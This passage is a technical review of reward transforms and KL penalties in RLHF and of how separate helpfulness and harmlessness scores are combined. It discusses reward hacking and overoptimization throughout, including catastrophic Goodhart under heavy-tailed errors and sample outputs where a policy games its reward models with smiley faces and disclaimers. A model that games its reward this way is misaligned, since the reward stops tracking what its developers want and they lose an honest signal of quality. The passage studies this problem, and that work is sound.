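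Methods compared at the same coefficient λ also reach different KL divergences. LSC pushes the policy harder than the sigmoid does, because its slope is close to 1 for poor answers while the sigmoid's never exceeds 0.25. LSC's reference is the 85th percentile of base scores, so if a prompt's base scores have a standard deviation of 2, its average answer starts 2.1 points below the reference, where LSC's slope is 0.89. PAR's average answer starts near its reference, where the slope is 0.25. The LSC policy therefore probably reached a higher KL divergence in the same number of steps, and Fu and colleagues did not run the sweep that would show how good it was at the KL divergence PAR reached.

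The judges and data differ too. Wang and colleagues didn't correct for length, and a general-purpose judge that prefers longer answers could have inflated LSC's results. The UltraFeedback data cover a wider range of requests than the helpfulness comparisons. None of these differences shows that PAR is the better curve, and the results are more informative about how each transform behaves under a very weak KL penalty.

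### Where the sigmoid adds little

Fu and colleagues also compared PAR with the raw score on Anthropic's helpfulness data, using four base models, three training algorithms, and GPT-5-nano as the judge. They included DPO as a reference point.

PPO training was much more stable with PAR than with the raw score on three of the four models. On Gemma2-9B, the win rate fell to zero with the raw score but remained stable with PAR. On Llama3.1-8B, it collapsed similarly with the raw score but stayed above 60% with PAR. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B-Base, didn't collapse with either reward, and PAR made little difference. Fu and colleagues suspect that its earlier training on reasoning makes it less sensitive to the shape of the reward.

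GRPO narrowed the gap on every model:

- On Gemma2-2B, both rewards were stable.
- On Gemma2-9B, both rewards showed mild late overoptimization, and DPO finished with the highest win rate.
- On Llama3.1-8B, the raw score's win rate fell from about 68% to 52%. PAR also declined but finished near 62%, and DPO reached about 74%.
- On Qwen3-4B-Base, the raw score finished ahead of PAR, at 84% against 81%.

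Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR also has little effect on the best checkpoint. A developer who saves the raw-score policy at several points and picks the best one would lose little by not using PAR. The AlpacaEval comparison above uses every policy as it stood at the end of the pass, when the raw-score policy is far past its peak, so it measures how much worse that policy does when training isn't stopped in time.

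Protection against training too long is still useful, because judging many checkpoints costs money and automated judges can be wrong. When Fu and colleagues doubled the training to two passes, the win rates of min-max and WARM, a method that averages the weights of several reward models, fell in the second pass, while PAR's held steady. The transformed reward also levels off while the win rate is still high, so developers can use it to decide when to stop without extra evaluation. Raw scores keep rising as quality falls, so they give no such signal.

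Two of the paper's authors checked the automated judge, GPT-5-nano, on 200 comparisons of PAR answers with base answers. They preferred PAR's answer 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, close to the judge's 68.5%, and agreed with its individual verdicts about 75% of the time. This supports the judge for PAR's own runs but doesn't test whether people would see the same gap between PAR and the raw score.

### A stronger KL penalty in disguise

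Most of the improvement over the raw score in the benchmark table doesn't need curvature. Min-max rescaling, which has no curvature, raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 0.1% to 67.0%, and PAR added another 3.8 points. That additional gain is uncertain because each method was trained only once and, with 805 prompts, sampling error alone is about 1.6 points on each win rate.

Min-max scaling divides the reward by the range of the scores, which multiplies the effective λ by that range. A curved transform has a similar effect, but the size of the effect varies with the score. Near a centred score z, a transform with slope u′(z) acts like the raw score trained with a coefficient of λ/u′(z). The table gives this effective coefficient for λ = 0.005, assuming that min-max divides by a range of 20 points.

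| Centred score | Raw score | Min-max | LSC | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.28 |
| −2 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.048 |
| 0 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.042 | 0.048 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

PAR at least quadruples the penalty at every score. LSC barely changes it below the reference, where most answers start, and did worst of the three transforms that prevented the collapse. The policy collapsed under standardising, which divides by a standard deviation instead of a range and would only double λ if that standard deviation were 2. It also collapsed under clipping, even though the clipped reward is bounded at any moment. Clipping doesn't shrink scores inside its limits, and those limits rise with the policy's scores because they follow the running mean.

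Fu and colleagues also raised the penalty λ from 0.01 to 0.1 on the raw score, which lowered the reward model's score and improved the win rate. Capping the score had a similar effect. They take both results as support for bounding the reward, but raising λ does not bound the reward, and its effect fits the simpler explanation that the original penalty was too weak.

A survey of reward hacking by Wang and colleagues lists limiting how hard training optimises and changing the shape of the reward as separate remedies. A transform does both, and only a comparison at equal KL divergence can separate their effects. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty doesn't improve quality at a given distance from the starting policy. If that holds generally, the LSC advantage at matched KL can't come from a stronger penalty, so the 2024 sweep is the better evidence that the shape itself helps. However,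 the sweep used only one small policy and one family of reward models.

### A steadier critic

Fu and colleagues also argue that a bounded reward stabilizes PPO's value function, or critic. They show that PAR gives a lower and more stable critic loss than the raw score.

The critic minimises squared errors, so its loss is smaller partly because the rewards are smaller. Dividing every reward by 20 divides the loss by 400, even if the critic's predictions are no more accurate relative to the rewards. The paper's loose bound on the variance of the return adds little support, and it holds only if the KL penalty at every token also stays small.

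The comparison across algorithms is more convincing. A2C, an older relative of PPO, also uses a critic but doesn't clip its policy updates. On Gemma2-2B with A2C, the raw-score policy's win rate dropped to 40%, while PAR's stayed near 74%. With GRPO, which has no critic, the difference between the rewards was much smaller.

In the A2C run, the reward model's score rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 while the win rate fell, which is overoptimization. The score then dropped to 1.7, which is a training failure, because a policy that exploits its reward model should keep scoring highly. A steadier critic explains why PAR avoids such a crash, but not why the score and win rate diverge earlier or why flattening the reward at high scores would prevent that.

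### What GRPO leaves of a transform

GRPO helps separate these explanations, because its normalisation cancels any shrinking of the rewards and it has no critic whose training could be stabilised. Any remaining benefit has to come from changes to the spacing of scores within a group.

With two responses per group, every strictly increasing transform gives the same training signal, because the better response gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1 however far apart their scores are. In larger groups, the choice of transform can still affect the signal. For example, a prompt might have five responses with centred scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 8, where the 8 may be an error.

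| Centred score | Advantage, raw score | Advantage, LSC | Advantage, PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.01 | −1.81 | −1.73 |
| 1 | −0.65 | −0.30 | −0.45 |
| 2 | −0.29 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 1.87 | 0.94 | 1.03 |

The raw score mostly pushes the policy towards the outlier, while both curves mostly push it away from the worst response. Fu and colleagues used groups of five, so a difference like this could have produced PAR's 10-point lead on Llama3.1-8B. One run on one model isn't enough to establish that, and the raw score did better on Qwen3-4B-Base.

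Normalisation also restores the incentive to improve responses that are already good. If all five responses score between 4 and 5 above the reference, GRPO divides their small differences in transformed reward by an equally small standard deviation, so the advantages don't shrink. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) observe in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* that reward models often give nearly identical scores to the responses in a group late in training, when the responses have become more alike.

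An experiment that stretched the scores instead of compressing them gives further evidence that spacing matters. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) raised the absolute value of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign, which stretches the extremes but leaves the ranking of responses the same in every run. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on these scores with GRPO and evaluated it on 128 held-out prompts with a stronger reward model. In runs with a KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the training score generally kept rising. This doesn't show that compressing ordinary scores helps as much as stretching them hurts.

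### Rare and extreme errors

A theoretical argument for a ceiling that doesn't depend on the algorithm concerns how often a reward model gives a very large score by mistake. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the learned score as true quality plus an error and ask whether a KL penalty keeps the error from dominating.

Whether saturation reduces overoptimization depends on how fast the probability of a score above t falls as t grows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability eventually exceeds e^(−at) for every positive a. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the base policy is arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy copies the base policy almost all the time and very occasionally gives a response with an enormous score.

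Suppose the base policy's outputs score above t with probability 1/t³, so they score above 10,000 one time in a trillion. A policy whose outputs do so one time in a thousand has an average score 15 points higher, and its KL divergence from the base policy is about 0.001 · ln(10⁹), or 0.02. Scoring above a million one time in 100,000 adds the same 15 points with a KL divergence of only 0.0003. If the tail fell as e^(−t) instead, either policy would gain about 10 points with a KL divergence of about 10, so the KL penalty would limit such gains.

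A policy of this kind can score very well and be no better than the base policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They point out that a bounded reward prevents it. Under PAR, a response that occurs one time in a thousand can add at most 0.001 to the average reward, whatever its raw score.

The exponential solution gives a precise version of this protection. Suppose the transform has a ceiling u_max. The factor by which the ideal policy raises the probability of a response is

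π*(y|x)/π0(y|x) = exp(u(x, y)/λ)/Z(x) ≤ exp(u_max/λ)/Z(x)

Z is the base policy's average of exp(u/λ), which by Jensen's inequality is at least exp(E_π0[u]/λ). Hence

π*(y|x)/π0(y|x) ≤ exp((u_max − E_π0[u])/λ)

Training can't multiply any response's probability by more than this factor, whatever errors the reward model makes. For PAR with references drawn at random from the base policy, the maximum reward is 1 and the base policy's average reward is 0.5, because a random base response beats another half the time. The limit is then exp(0.5/λ), which is 1.65 at λ = 1 and about 22,000 at λ = 0.05. At λ = 0.05, any set of responses that the base policy produces less than once in 2.2 million samples will stay below 1% of the trained policy's output.

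For LSC, whose ceiling is 0, the exact limit is 1/Z, where Z is the average of σ(z)^(1/λ) over base responses. Z is the probability that a response from the base policy satisfies all 1/λ raters on the panel. If Z is 1%, no response can become more than 100 times as likely as it was under the base policy. The raw score has no ceiling and no such limit.

The limit weakens quickly as λ falls. Suppose the prompt with responses A, B and C has a fourth possible response, D, which is nonsense. The base policy writes D once in a billion attempts, and the reward model scores it 30 points above B, the reference. The table gives the probability that the ideal policy answers with D.

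| λ | Raw score | LSC | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 3 in a billion | 2 in a billion |
| 0.05 | almost 100% | 8 in 100 million | 7 in 100 million |
| 0.005 | almost 100% | 93% | 83% |

At the coefficient Fu and colleagues used, the policy would in theory mostly output D under both curves. Their PAR policies did not collapse, which suggests that training was far from the ideal solution and that small gradients near the ceiling did more to prevent collapse than the ceiling itself.

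Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's estimated probability that a response beats a base response stopped tracking the judge's verdicts above about 0.8. They argue that PAR limits optimisation in that unreliable range. Moving from 0.8 to 1 adds only 0.2 to the PAR reward, but at λ = 0.005 that raises the response's weight in the ideal policy by a factor of e^40. Their argument holds for a policy that learns slowly from small rewards, but it would fail for one that had time to converge.

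### Are real reward errors heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the scores of existing reward models. They used Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, and the scores were roughly normal. On random token sequences, the score distribution was approximately normal for another reward model and ambiguous for Starling.

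They also searched for token sequences with unusually high Starling scores. The best one scored about 1.9 points above the base model's average, but the base model was so unlikely to write it that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points. A KL penalty would easily prevent that. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so better exploits could exist.

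Zhang and colleagues report one setting where training itself produced extreme scores. They used GRPO to train a policy to find token sequences that an 8-billion-parameter reward model would score highly, whether or not the text made sense. With a KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores grew faster than a normal distribution's, and a second reward model's rating of the decoded text rose and then fell. Unlike a normal training run, the attack passed token codes directly to the reward model and left out the prompt. The result shows that a modern reward model can have such weaknesses, but it gives little evidence of how often ordinary fine-tuning finds them.

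Overoptimization can occur without heavy tails, though. Gao and colleagues observed it in reward models similar to ones that look light-tailed in Kwa and colleagues' tests. Kwa and colleagues prove that light-tailed errors do no lasting harm if they are independent of true quality, and they attribute the discrepancy to errors that depend on quality. Their example is a reward model that makes errors only on mediocre responses. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses whose errors raised their scores, so optimizing hard leads back to average quality, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every quality level.

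A ceiling on the reward can also do harm. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose results depend on a few huge gains or losses, which a clipped reward would teach it to ignore. This matters less for chat answers, whose quality probably doesn't vary as widely, but it could matter for tasks where one excellent result is worth many good ones.

They also warn that the curve has to apply to each response's score separately. If training maximises the sigmoid of the average score, minus a KL penalty, a rare response with an enormous score can still push the average to any level while adding almost nothing to the KL divergence. Once the sigmoid is nearly flat, the best way to improve the objective is to lower the KL divergence, so the policy returns to the base policy apart from that rare response.

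### Changing the penalty instead

Zhang and colleagues propose keeping the raw score and replacing the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which has an order α above 1 and penalises large increases in a response's probability more heavily. They show that the best policy under a limit on this divergence is

π*(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) · (r(x, y) − t)₊^(1/(α−1))

The subscript + means that any score below the threshold t counts as zero, and the limit on the divergence determines t. With α = 2, a response's weight grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds t, whereas a KL penalty would make the weight grow exponentially with the score.

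This is close to a concave transform. Setting the weight equal to exp(u/λ) gives u = (λ/(α − 1)) · log(r − t), so the Rényi policy is the one that KL-penalised training would reach on the logarithm of the score above t. IRT with ρ = 1 also uses a logarithm above its threshold. In the experiments with stretched scores, the stronger reward model's score typically rose and then levelled off for every α from 2 to 10, whereas it collapsed under the KL penalty. Those runs are indirect evidence for a logarithmic curve, but they covered only one policy and an artificial distortion of the scores.

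### Limits on the average score

Another way to stop in time is to decide how high the score should go. Ted Moskovitz and colleagues proposed this in 2023 as constrained reinforcement learning, in work on combining several reward models. As *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes the method, developers first train policies on the reward model without any KL penalty and plot the results against a more trusted evaluation. The score at which the trusted evaluation peaks is the proxy point. They repeat this several times and keep the most cautious value. They then train a new policy to reach that score while staying as close as possible to the base policy:

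minimise KL(π‖π0) subject to E_π[r] = θ

where θ is the proxy point. With several reward models, each has its own θ. Other versions treat the thresholds as minimum standards. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), for example, maximises one main objective while requiring a minimum level on each of the others.

Training enforces the constraint with a multiplier μ, which rises while the average score is below θ and falls when it is above. For fixed μ, the best policy is proportional to π0 · exp(μ · r), which is also the best policy for the raw score with KL coefficient λ = 1/μ. For the prompt with responses A, B and C, a target average of 3.65 gives the same policy as training on the raw score at λ = 1, which gives C a probability of 71%. The method therefore chooses the KL coefficient automatically and does not change the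 relative spacing of the scores.

A saturating curve such as LSC reduces the reward for each response that is already good, prompt by prompt. A threshold θ on the average reward lets a response far above θ make up for one far below, and a single threshold for the whole dataset also lets easy prompts make up for hard ones. Heavy-tailed errors would be especially damaging with such a threshold. By Kwa and colleagues' theorem, a policy could reach any average score with a KL divergence near zero by giving rare responses with enormous scores, and the solution to the constrained problem is the policy with the smallest KL divergence that meets the threshold.

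Constrained training has one clear advantage, because its target comes from measuring where quality peaks. LSC's 85th percentile and PAR's random base answers are convenient choices without such evidence. The need for this measurement is also the method's main drawback. Wang and colleagues object that finding the threshold requires access to the true preferences, and that developers who could easily consult those could stop training at the peak instead. A developer could combine the two approaches by applying a curve to each response's score and using a measured threshold to decide where the curve should flatten.

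## Adding transformed scores as a logical AND

Developers usually want several things from a response at once. It should be helpful and harmless, for example, and perhaps accurate too. The common method is to train one reward model for each attribute and add the scores with weights:

R = w · r_help + (1 − w) · r_harm

In a sum like this, a gain on one attribute can make up for a loss on the other. With equal weights, a response that loses one point of harmlessness and gains one point of helpfulness keeps the same R, whether it started harmless or dangerous. Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, describes the same property in additive value functions generally, where the gain in one attribute that offsets a given loss in the other is constant over the whole range.

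Wang and colleagues use two responses to illustrate the problem with adding raw scores. Raters prefer the first response to the reference 90% of the time on each of two attributes. They prefer the second to the reference 45% of the time on one attribute and 99% of the time on the other. In log-odds, the first scores 2.20 + 2.20 and the second −0.20 + 4.60, so both total 4.39. Training on the raw sum therefore leaves the base policy's odds between the two responses unchanged, although anyone who wants both attributes would choose the first.

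### Deriving the sum

The remedy follows the same steps as the single-score transform. A response is good on attribute i if a rater would prefer it, on that attribute, to the reference for that attribute. The goal is now the base policy conditioned on a response that is good on every attribute, with the same exponent 1/λ as before:

π_target(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) · p(good on all | x, y)^(1/λ)

KL-penalised training reaches this target if the reward is log p(good on all | x, y). Each reward model supplies only the probability for its own attribute, σ(z_i), and these separate probabilities don't determine how often the verdicts coincide. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that, for a given prompt and response, the verdict on each attribute is independent of the verdicts on the others. The joint probability is then the product of the separate ones, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

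u(x, y) = log[σ(z₁) · σ(z₂) · … · σ(z_n)] = log σ(z₁) + log σ(z₂) + … + log σ(z_n)

This is their Theorem 2, which also requires the Bradley–Terry model to hold for every attribute. In the example, the first response has a joint probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the second 0.45 × 0.99 = 0.446. At λ = 1, training multiplies the odds of the first against the second by about 1.818. At λ = 0.05, the factor is 1.818²⁰, or about 156,000.

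### If the verdicts depend on each other

The assumption is that the verdicts on a single fixed response are independent. It can still hold when helpfulness and harmlessness trade off across responses, as they did among the base policy's answers in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

Whether the verdicts are independent depends on who gives them. If one rater judges helpfulness and another, chosen separately, judges harmlessness, their verdicts on a given response are independent by design. This reading suits data like that of Wang and colleagues, who kept helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in separate sets. A developer may instead want a single user to find the response both helpful and harmless, and one person's two verdicts can be closely linked.

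Suppose raters are split evenly over whether a piece of medical advice is correct. Those who believe it call it helpful and harmless, and the rest call it neither. Each attribute has a probability of 0.5, and so does the pair, but the product is 0.25. Now suppose the response gives drug doses, and the raters who find it detailed enough to be useful are the same ones who find it detailed enough to be dangerous. Each probability is still 0.5, but nobody finds the response good on both. In general, the separate probabilities confine the joint one only to a range:

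max(0, p_A + p_B − 1) ≤ p(both) ≤ min(p_A, p_B)

| p_A | p_B | Sum of raw scores | Product | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.39 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.45 | 0.99 | 4.39 | 0.446 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.95 | 2.10 | 0.285 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

In Wang and colleagues' example, the first response is between 1.8 and about 2 times as likely as the second to be good on both attributes, regardless of how raters' verdicts on the two attributes are correlated. The comparison in the last two rows does depend on that correlation. The product is slightly higher for the lopsided response, but the balanced one could be better or much worse.

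The independence assumption matters little when at least one probability is near 0 or 1, and a good deal when both are in the middle. It matters more with more attributes. Ten attributes at 0.9 have a product of 0.35, but the true joint probability could be anything from 0 to 0.9. A small λ also magnifies the error. If the true probability is 0.5 and the product is 0.25, then at λ = 0.05 the response gets about a millionth of the weight it should have.

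Abbas surveys one fix, the utility copula, which combines single-attribute assessments while explicitly modeling the dependence between attributes. To fit a copula here, a developer would need the same raters to judge the same responses on both attributes.

### Where the sum still compensates

Even with independent verdicts, the transformed sum doesn't behave like an AND everywhere. The slope of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), which equals σ(−z). For small changes, the number of points on B that offset one point on A is therefore

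trade-off rate = σ(−z_A) / σ(−z_B)

For a raw sum with equal weights the rate is always 1. Under LSC it depends on where the response stands on both attributes.

| Centred score on A | Centred score on B | Points of B that offset one point of A |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | −4 | 1.0 |
| −4 | 0 | 2.0 |
| −2 | 2 | 7.4 |
| −4 | 4 | 55 |
| 2 | 4 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.0 |

The transform works as intended when a response fails on A and is comfortably good on B, because further gains on B then add almost nothing to the sum. If both scores are below their references, though, both slopes lie between 0.5 and 1, so the trade-off rate between A and B lies between 1/2 and 2. A raw sum with weights of one third and two thirds already has a rate of 2. LSC's sum is therefore nearly an ordinary weighted sum for responses that fail on both attributes.

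A response with centred scores of −1 and −7, which might be a slightly unhelpful but very dangerous answer, gets the same LSC reward as one scoring −4.14 on both attributes. Under the raw sum, it would be equivalent to a response scoring −4 on both, so LSC penalises the imbalance by only 0.14 points per attribute. A response scoring 1 and 7 gets the same LSC reward as one scoring 1.77 on both, compared with 4 under the raw sum, so the penalty is 2.2 points per attribute. Lowering λ changes neither penalty, because it scales both attributes' slopes equally.

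The share of responses in the compensatory region depends on the references. If the two scores were independent across the base policy's responses, 25% of responses would fall below both references if both references were at the median, and 72% if both were at the 85th percentile. The lower references that Wang and colleagues chose for combined attributes therefore also put more of the base policy's responses in the region where the sum works as an AND.

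### Reference scores as weights

LSC's sum has no weights, and Wang and colleagues say that adding weights would lack a clear motivation or interpretation. The reference values set the balance between the rewards instead. A lower reference for A makes A's reward saturate sooner, and training then concentrates on B.

They chose the references based on the weights that worked best for the raw scores. In best-of-n sampling, which they call best-of-k, equal weights worked best, so they used the median for both attributes. In reinforcement learning, a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness worked best, so they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile. If a prompt's helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 2, this raises the reference by 1.35 points. For a response at the median on both attributes, the slope is then 0.79 for helpfulness and 0.50 for harmlessness. The ratio is 1.6, close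 to the 1.5 that weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give.

The match holds only at the medians. For a response four points above both medians, the ratio of the slopes is 3.7, and for one four points below both, it is about 1. Moving a reference therefore acts like a weight that grows as responses improve and has almost no effect on bad ones. A developer who wants harmlessness to count double among the worst responses can't achieve that by moving references, because no slope can exceed 1.

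Explicit weights could give one criterion more influence than another, and each weight scales the number of raters judging that criterion. The exponent 1/λ corresponds to the size of a panel of raters who must all approve, so at λ = 0.05, a weight of 2 on harmlessness and 1 on helpfulness corresponds to 40 raters judging harmlessness and 20 judging helpfulness.

### An older version of the idea

Psychologists faced the same problem when describing how people judge job applicants and patients. *Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing* (Ogilvie, 1978) gives the example of an airline choosing pilots. High intelligence can't make up for poor eyesight, so the airline rejects anyone whose eyesight is below a set minimum. A rule that requires a minimum on every attribute is called conjunctive. According to *Probabilistic Subset Conjunction* (Kohli and Jedidi, 2005), such rules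 first attracted notice in 1935, and people use them mainly to screen large numbers of options.

Strict cut-offs are awkward to fit to data, and in 1970 the psychologist Einhorn proposed a smooth approximation. If X_i are the scores on each attribute and Y is the judge's overall rating,

log Y = b₁ log X₁ + b₂ log X₂ + … + b_n log X_n

The sum of log σ(z_i) is LSC's sum with X_i equal to σ(z_i) and every b_i equal to 1. The logarithm is steepest near zero, so differences among low scores count most. Einhorn expected people to judge this way when accepting a bad option had serious consequences, and developers have the same concern about harmful answers.

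The evidence that people really combine scores this way is weak. Ogilvie reviews a series of tests in which a weighted sum usually fitted judges' decisions at least as well as the conjunctive formula. In one of Einhorn's own studies, the conjunctive formula fitted students' job preferences better, but in another, the two fitted graduate admissions decisions equally well. Ogilvie then ran two experiments in which people rated 40 job applicants from six numerical scores. The weighted sum did better overall. The conjunctive formula matched it in the first experiment when the instructions stressed the cost of a bad hire, and in the second only when the scores had labels and the stakes were low.

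Part of the reason may be the formula. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*, which reanalysed clinicians' ratings of personality-test profiles, blames earlier failures on a lack of good nonlinear models. It found that a scatter model fitted better than the weighted sum. Ganzach and Czaczkes (1995), in *On detecting nonlinear noncompensatory judgment strategies*, describe that model as a weighted sum plus a term for how widely one person's scores are spread around each other. LSC's sum is roughly a scatter model too. For scores close to their mean z̄,

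Σ log σ(z_i) ≈ n · log σ(z̄) − ½ · σ(z̄)(1 − σ(z̄)) · Σ(z_i − z̄)²

The penalty on variance is largest at the reference, where it is one eighth of a point of reward per unit of variance, and it shrinks as scores move above or below the reference.

A good fit to past judgments also isn't enough to choose which rule to train a policy on. Kohli and Jedidi gave each attribute a probability of being acceptable, assumed these probabilities were independent, and multiplied them, as in Theorem 2. They also allowed looser rules that require only some of the criteria. On 569 breast tumours, a rule requiring at least two of seven signs fitted the diagnoses about as well as a logistic regression, which is compensatory. But for one lopsided combination of signs, the regression gave a 0.2% chance of cancer and the rule gave more than 61%. No tumour in the data had that combination, because cancerous cells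 tend to change on several features at once.

Something similar happens with reward models. A raw sum and an LSC sum may agree on nearly every response in a dataset but disagree on those that score high on one reward and low on another, and training can push the policy toward those responses.

Economists arrive at products by another route. Panchal, in *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, sets out a result from Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's textbook on decisions with several objectives. If a person's attitude to gambles on each attribute doesn't depend on the level of the other, their utility must have the form

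u = k_A · u_A + k_B · u_B + k_AB · u_A · u_B

If k_AB is zero, the utility is additive. Otherwise, it can be rescaled into a product. The attributes are complements if k_AB is positive and substitutes if it is negative. *Multiplicative Utility Functions* extends this sum-or-product result to any number of attributes, using only as many assumptions as there are attributes. Each assumption concerns either trade-offs between two attributes or gambles over one. The paper also sketches an application to a six-attribute planning problem in Mexico City.

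An AND treats attributes as complements, since helpfulness is worth more in a response that is also harmless. LSC's sum has no product term, so as a utility function it is additive and doesn't capture this. Suppose a response that scores well on an attribute has a 0.9 probability of being good on it, and one that scores poorly has a 0.1 probability. One policy chooses with equal probability between responses that score well on both attributes and responses that score poorly on both. Another always gives a response that scores well on one and poorly on the other. Both policies earn an average LSC reward of −2.41, although the first policy's responses are good on both attributes 41% of the time and the second's only 9%.

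For a single prompt, KL-penalised training corrects this because the ideal policy depends on exp(u/λ), which turns the sum of logs back into a product. If the base policy wrote all four kinds of response equally often, the trained policy at λ = 1 would give the one that is good on both attributes 81% of the time. This correction doesn't extend across prompts, because the objective averages over them. If two policies have the same KL divergence, LSC doesn't favour one that succeeds on both attributes for half of the prompts and neither for the rest over one that fails on exactly one attribute for every prompt.

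### Combining helpfulness and harmlessness with LSC

Wang and colleagues tested the sum of transformed scores with the base policy and the two reward models from their single-attribute runs. They compared it with a weighted sum of the raw scores, with weights from 0.1 to 0.9, and reported the weights that did best on their own measure. They counted a response as a win if the larger T5-XXL reward model scored it above the base policy's median for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

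They trained only on prompts from the helpfulness data, so the experiment covers mostly ordinary requests and doesn't show how the sum behaves when users try to extract something dangerous. Earlier work with the same comparisons had found helpfulness and harmlessness hard to reconcile and had to use more helpfulness prompts than harmlessness prompts.

With PPO, the LSC sum won more often than the best weighted sums at every KL divergence. The gap was modest near the base policy and very large far from it, where the raw-sum policies' win rate fell. The raw sum also made reward hacking worse than it was with one attribute. The policy produced responses with very high harmlessness scores, even though harmlessness had the smaller weight, and then exploited the helpfulness model more to keep its score high too. Compensation and overoptimization made each other worse, so it is hard to attribute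 the PPO gains to reducing one or the other.

Best-of-k sampling isolates the effect of the AND better. Wang and colleagues ran it with k from 1 to 191, and the LSC sum again beat the best weighted sum. Best-of-k uses only the order of the combined rewards. With a single attribute, LSC can't change that order, so any difference between the two sums must come from how they trade one attribute against the other. Best-of-191 also stays fairly close to the base policy, with a KL divergence of at most log 191 − 190/191, or about 4.3, while the PPO policies they compared in detail were at about 14. They attribute the best-of-k gains, and those of the PPO policies nearest the base policy, mainly to the AND.

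That seems right, with one qualification. If the harmlessness model wildly overrates a response, the error can be enough to give that response the highest raw sum, whereas under LSC it adds almost nothing. Some of the best-of-k advantage could come from limiting such errors. That part would still come from how LSC trades off the attributes, but not from a better balance between two accurate scores.

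The scores of individual responses fit this account. Wang and colleagues plotted each response's two centred scores against each other, for best-of-191 and for PPO at a KL divergence of about 14. Under LSC the responses clustered where the two scores were similar, while under the raw sum many scored much higher on one attribute than on the other. The transform had the same effect in both methods, even though PPO can train away the base policy's negative correlation between the attributes and best-of-k cannot.

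The win criterion favours LSC to some extent. For best-of-k, the base policy's medians served both as the references and as the thresholds a response had to exceed to win. So the experiment shows that LSC's sum gets more responses over two thresholds chosen in advance than a raw sum does, as Theorem 2 implies. It can't show that people would prefer the results, because the only judge in the combined runs was a reward model trained on the same comparisons. Wang and colleagues also compared LSC only with weighted sums, not with other rules that limit compensation, such as taking the lower of the two centred scores.

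### Transforming only the harmlessness score

Maura-Rivero and colleagues combined the same two attributes with IRT, the transform that is steep below a threshold τ and logarithmic above it. They left the helpfulness score raw:

R = IRT(r_harm) + r_help

This differs considerably from a logical AND. With their slope of b = 2, two points of helpfulness always offset one point of harmlessness lost below the threshold, however dangerous the response, and helpfulness never saturates. The experiment tests a different trade-off rate between the attributes.

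The experiments used Google's Gemma 2B for the policy and both reward models, with REINFORCE training on helpfulness prompts. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model then compared each policy's answers with those of a policy trained on the unweighted raw sum. It judged harmlessness on prompts from the harmlessness data and helpfulness on prompts from the helpfulness data. Excluding ties, the IRT policy won 75% of the harmlessness comparisons and 52% of the helpfulness comparisons. Ties made up 55% of the harmlessness comparisons, so the IRT policy won 34% of all harmlessness comparisons and lost 11%.

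The sample answers show the raw-sum policy exploiting both reward models. When asked for ideas about what makes up a culture, it gave a smiley face, said it hoped it had helped, and added that it was not a doctor. The IRT policy talked about community and religion. Maura-Rivero and colleagues chose these examples, so they may not be typical, but the disclaimer resembles the habit of recommending a professional that Wang and colleagues counted in their raw-reward policies.

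To find out which part of the curve was responsible, they removed each in turn. Setting ρ = 0 straightens the curve above the threshold, and setting b = 1 removes the extra steepness below it. The preference rate counts a tie as half a win.

| Setting | Harmlessness: win rate | ties | preference rate | Helpfulness: win rate | ties | preference rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full IRT (b = 2, ρ = 1) | 75% | 55% | 61% | 52% | 19% | 52% |
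| Curvature only (b = 1, ρ = 1) | 88% | 82% | 57% | 7% | 45% | 27% |
| Steep slope only (b = 2, ρ = 0) | 65% | 52% | 57% | 60% | 16% | 59% |

Maura-Rivero and colleagues conclude that the steep slope matters more than the curvature. The policy lost a little harmlessness and gained a little helpfulness when they removed the curvature, but it became useless without the steep slope because it dodged questions.

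The second row is hard to reconcile with the mathematics, though. With b = 1 and ρ = 1, the harmlessness reward is never steeper than the raw score, and above the threshold it is flatter. Training should therefore have pushed less towards harmlessness than the baseline did and made the policy more helpful. Instead, the policy became far less helpful.

Their grid search suggests an explanation. The table below gives win rates on the validation prompts for all 24 settings, with harmlessness first and helpfulness second. The last column averages the eight numbers in each row.

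| Setting | τ = −10 | τ = −1 | τ = 0 | τ = 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
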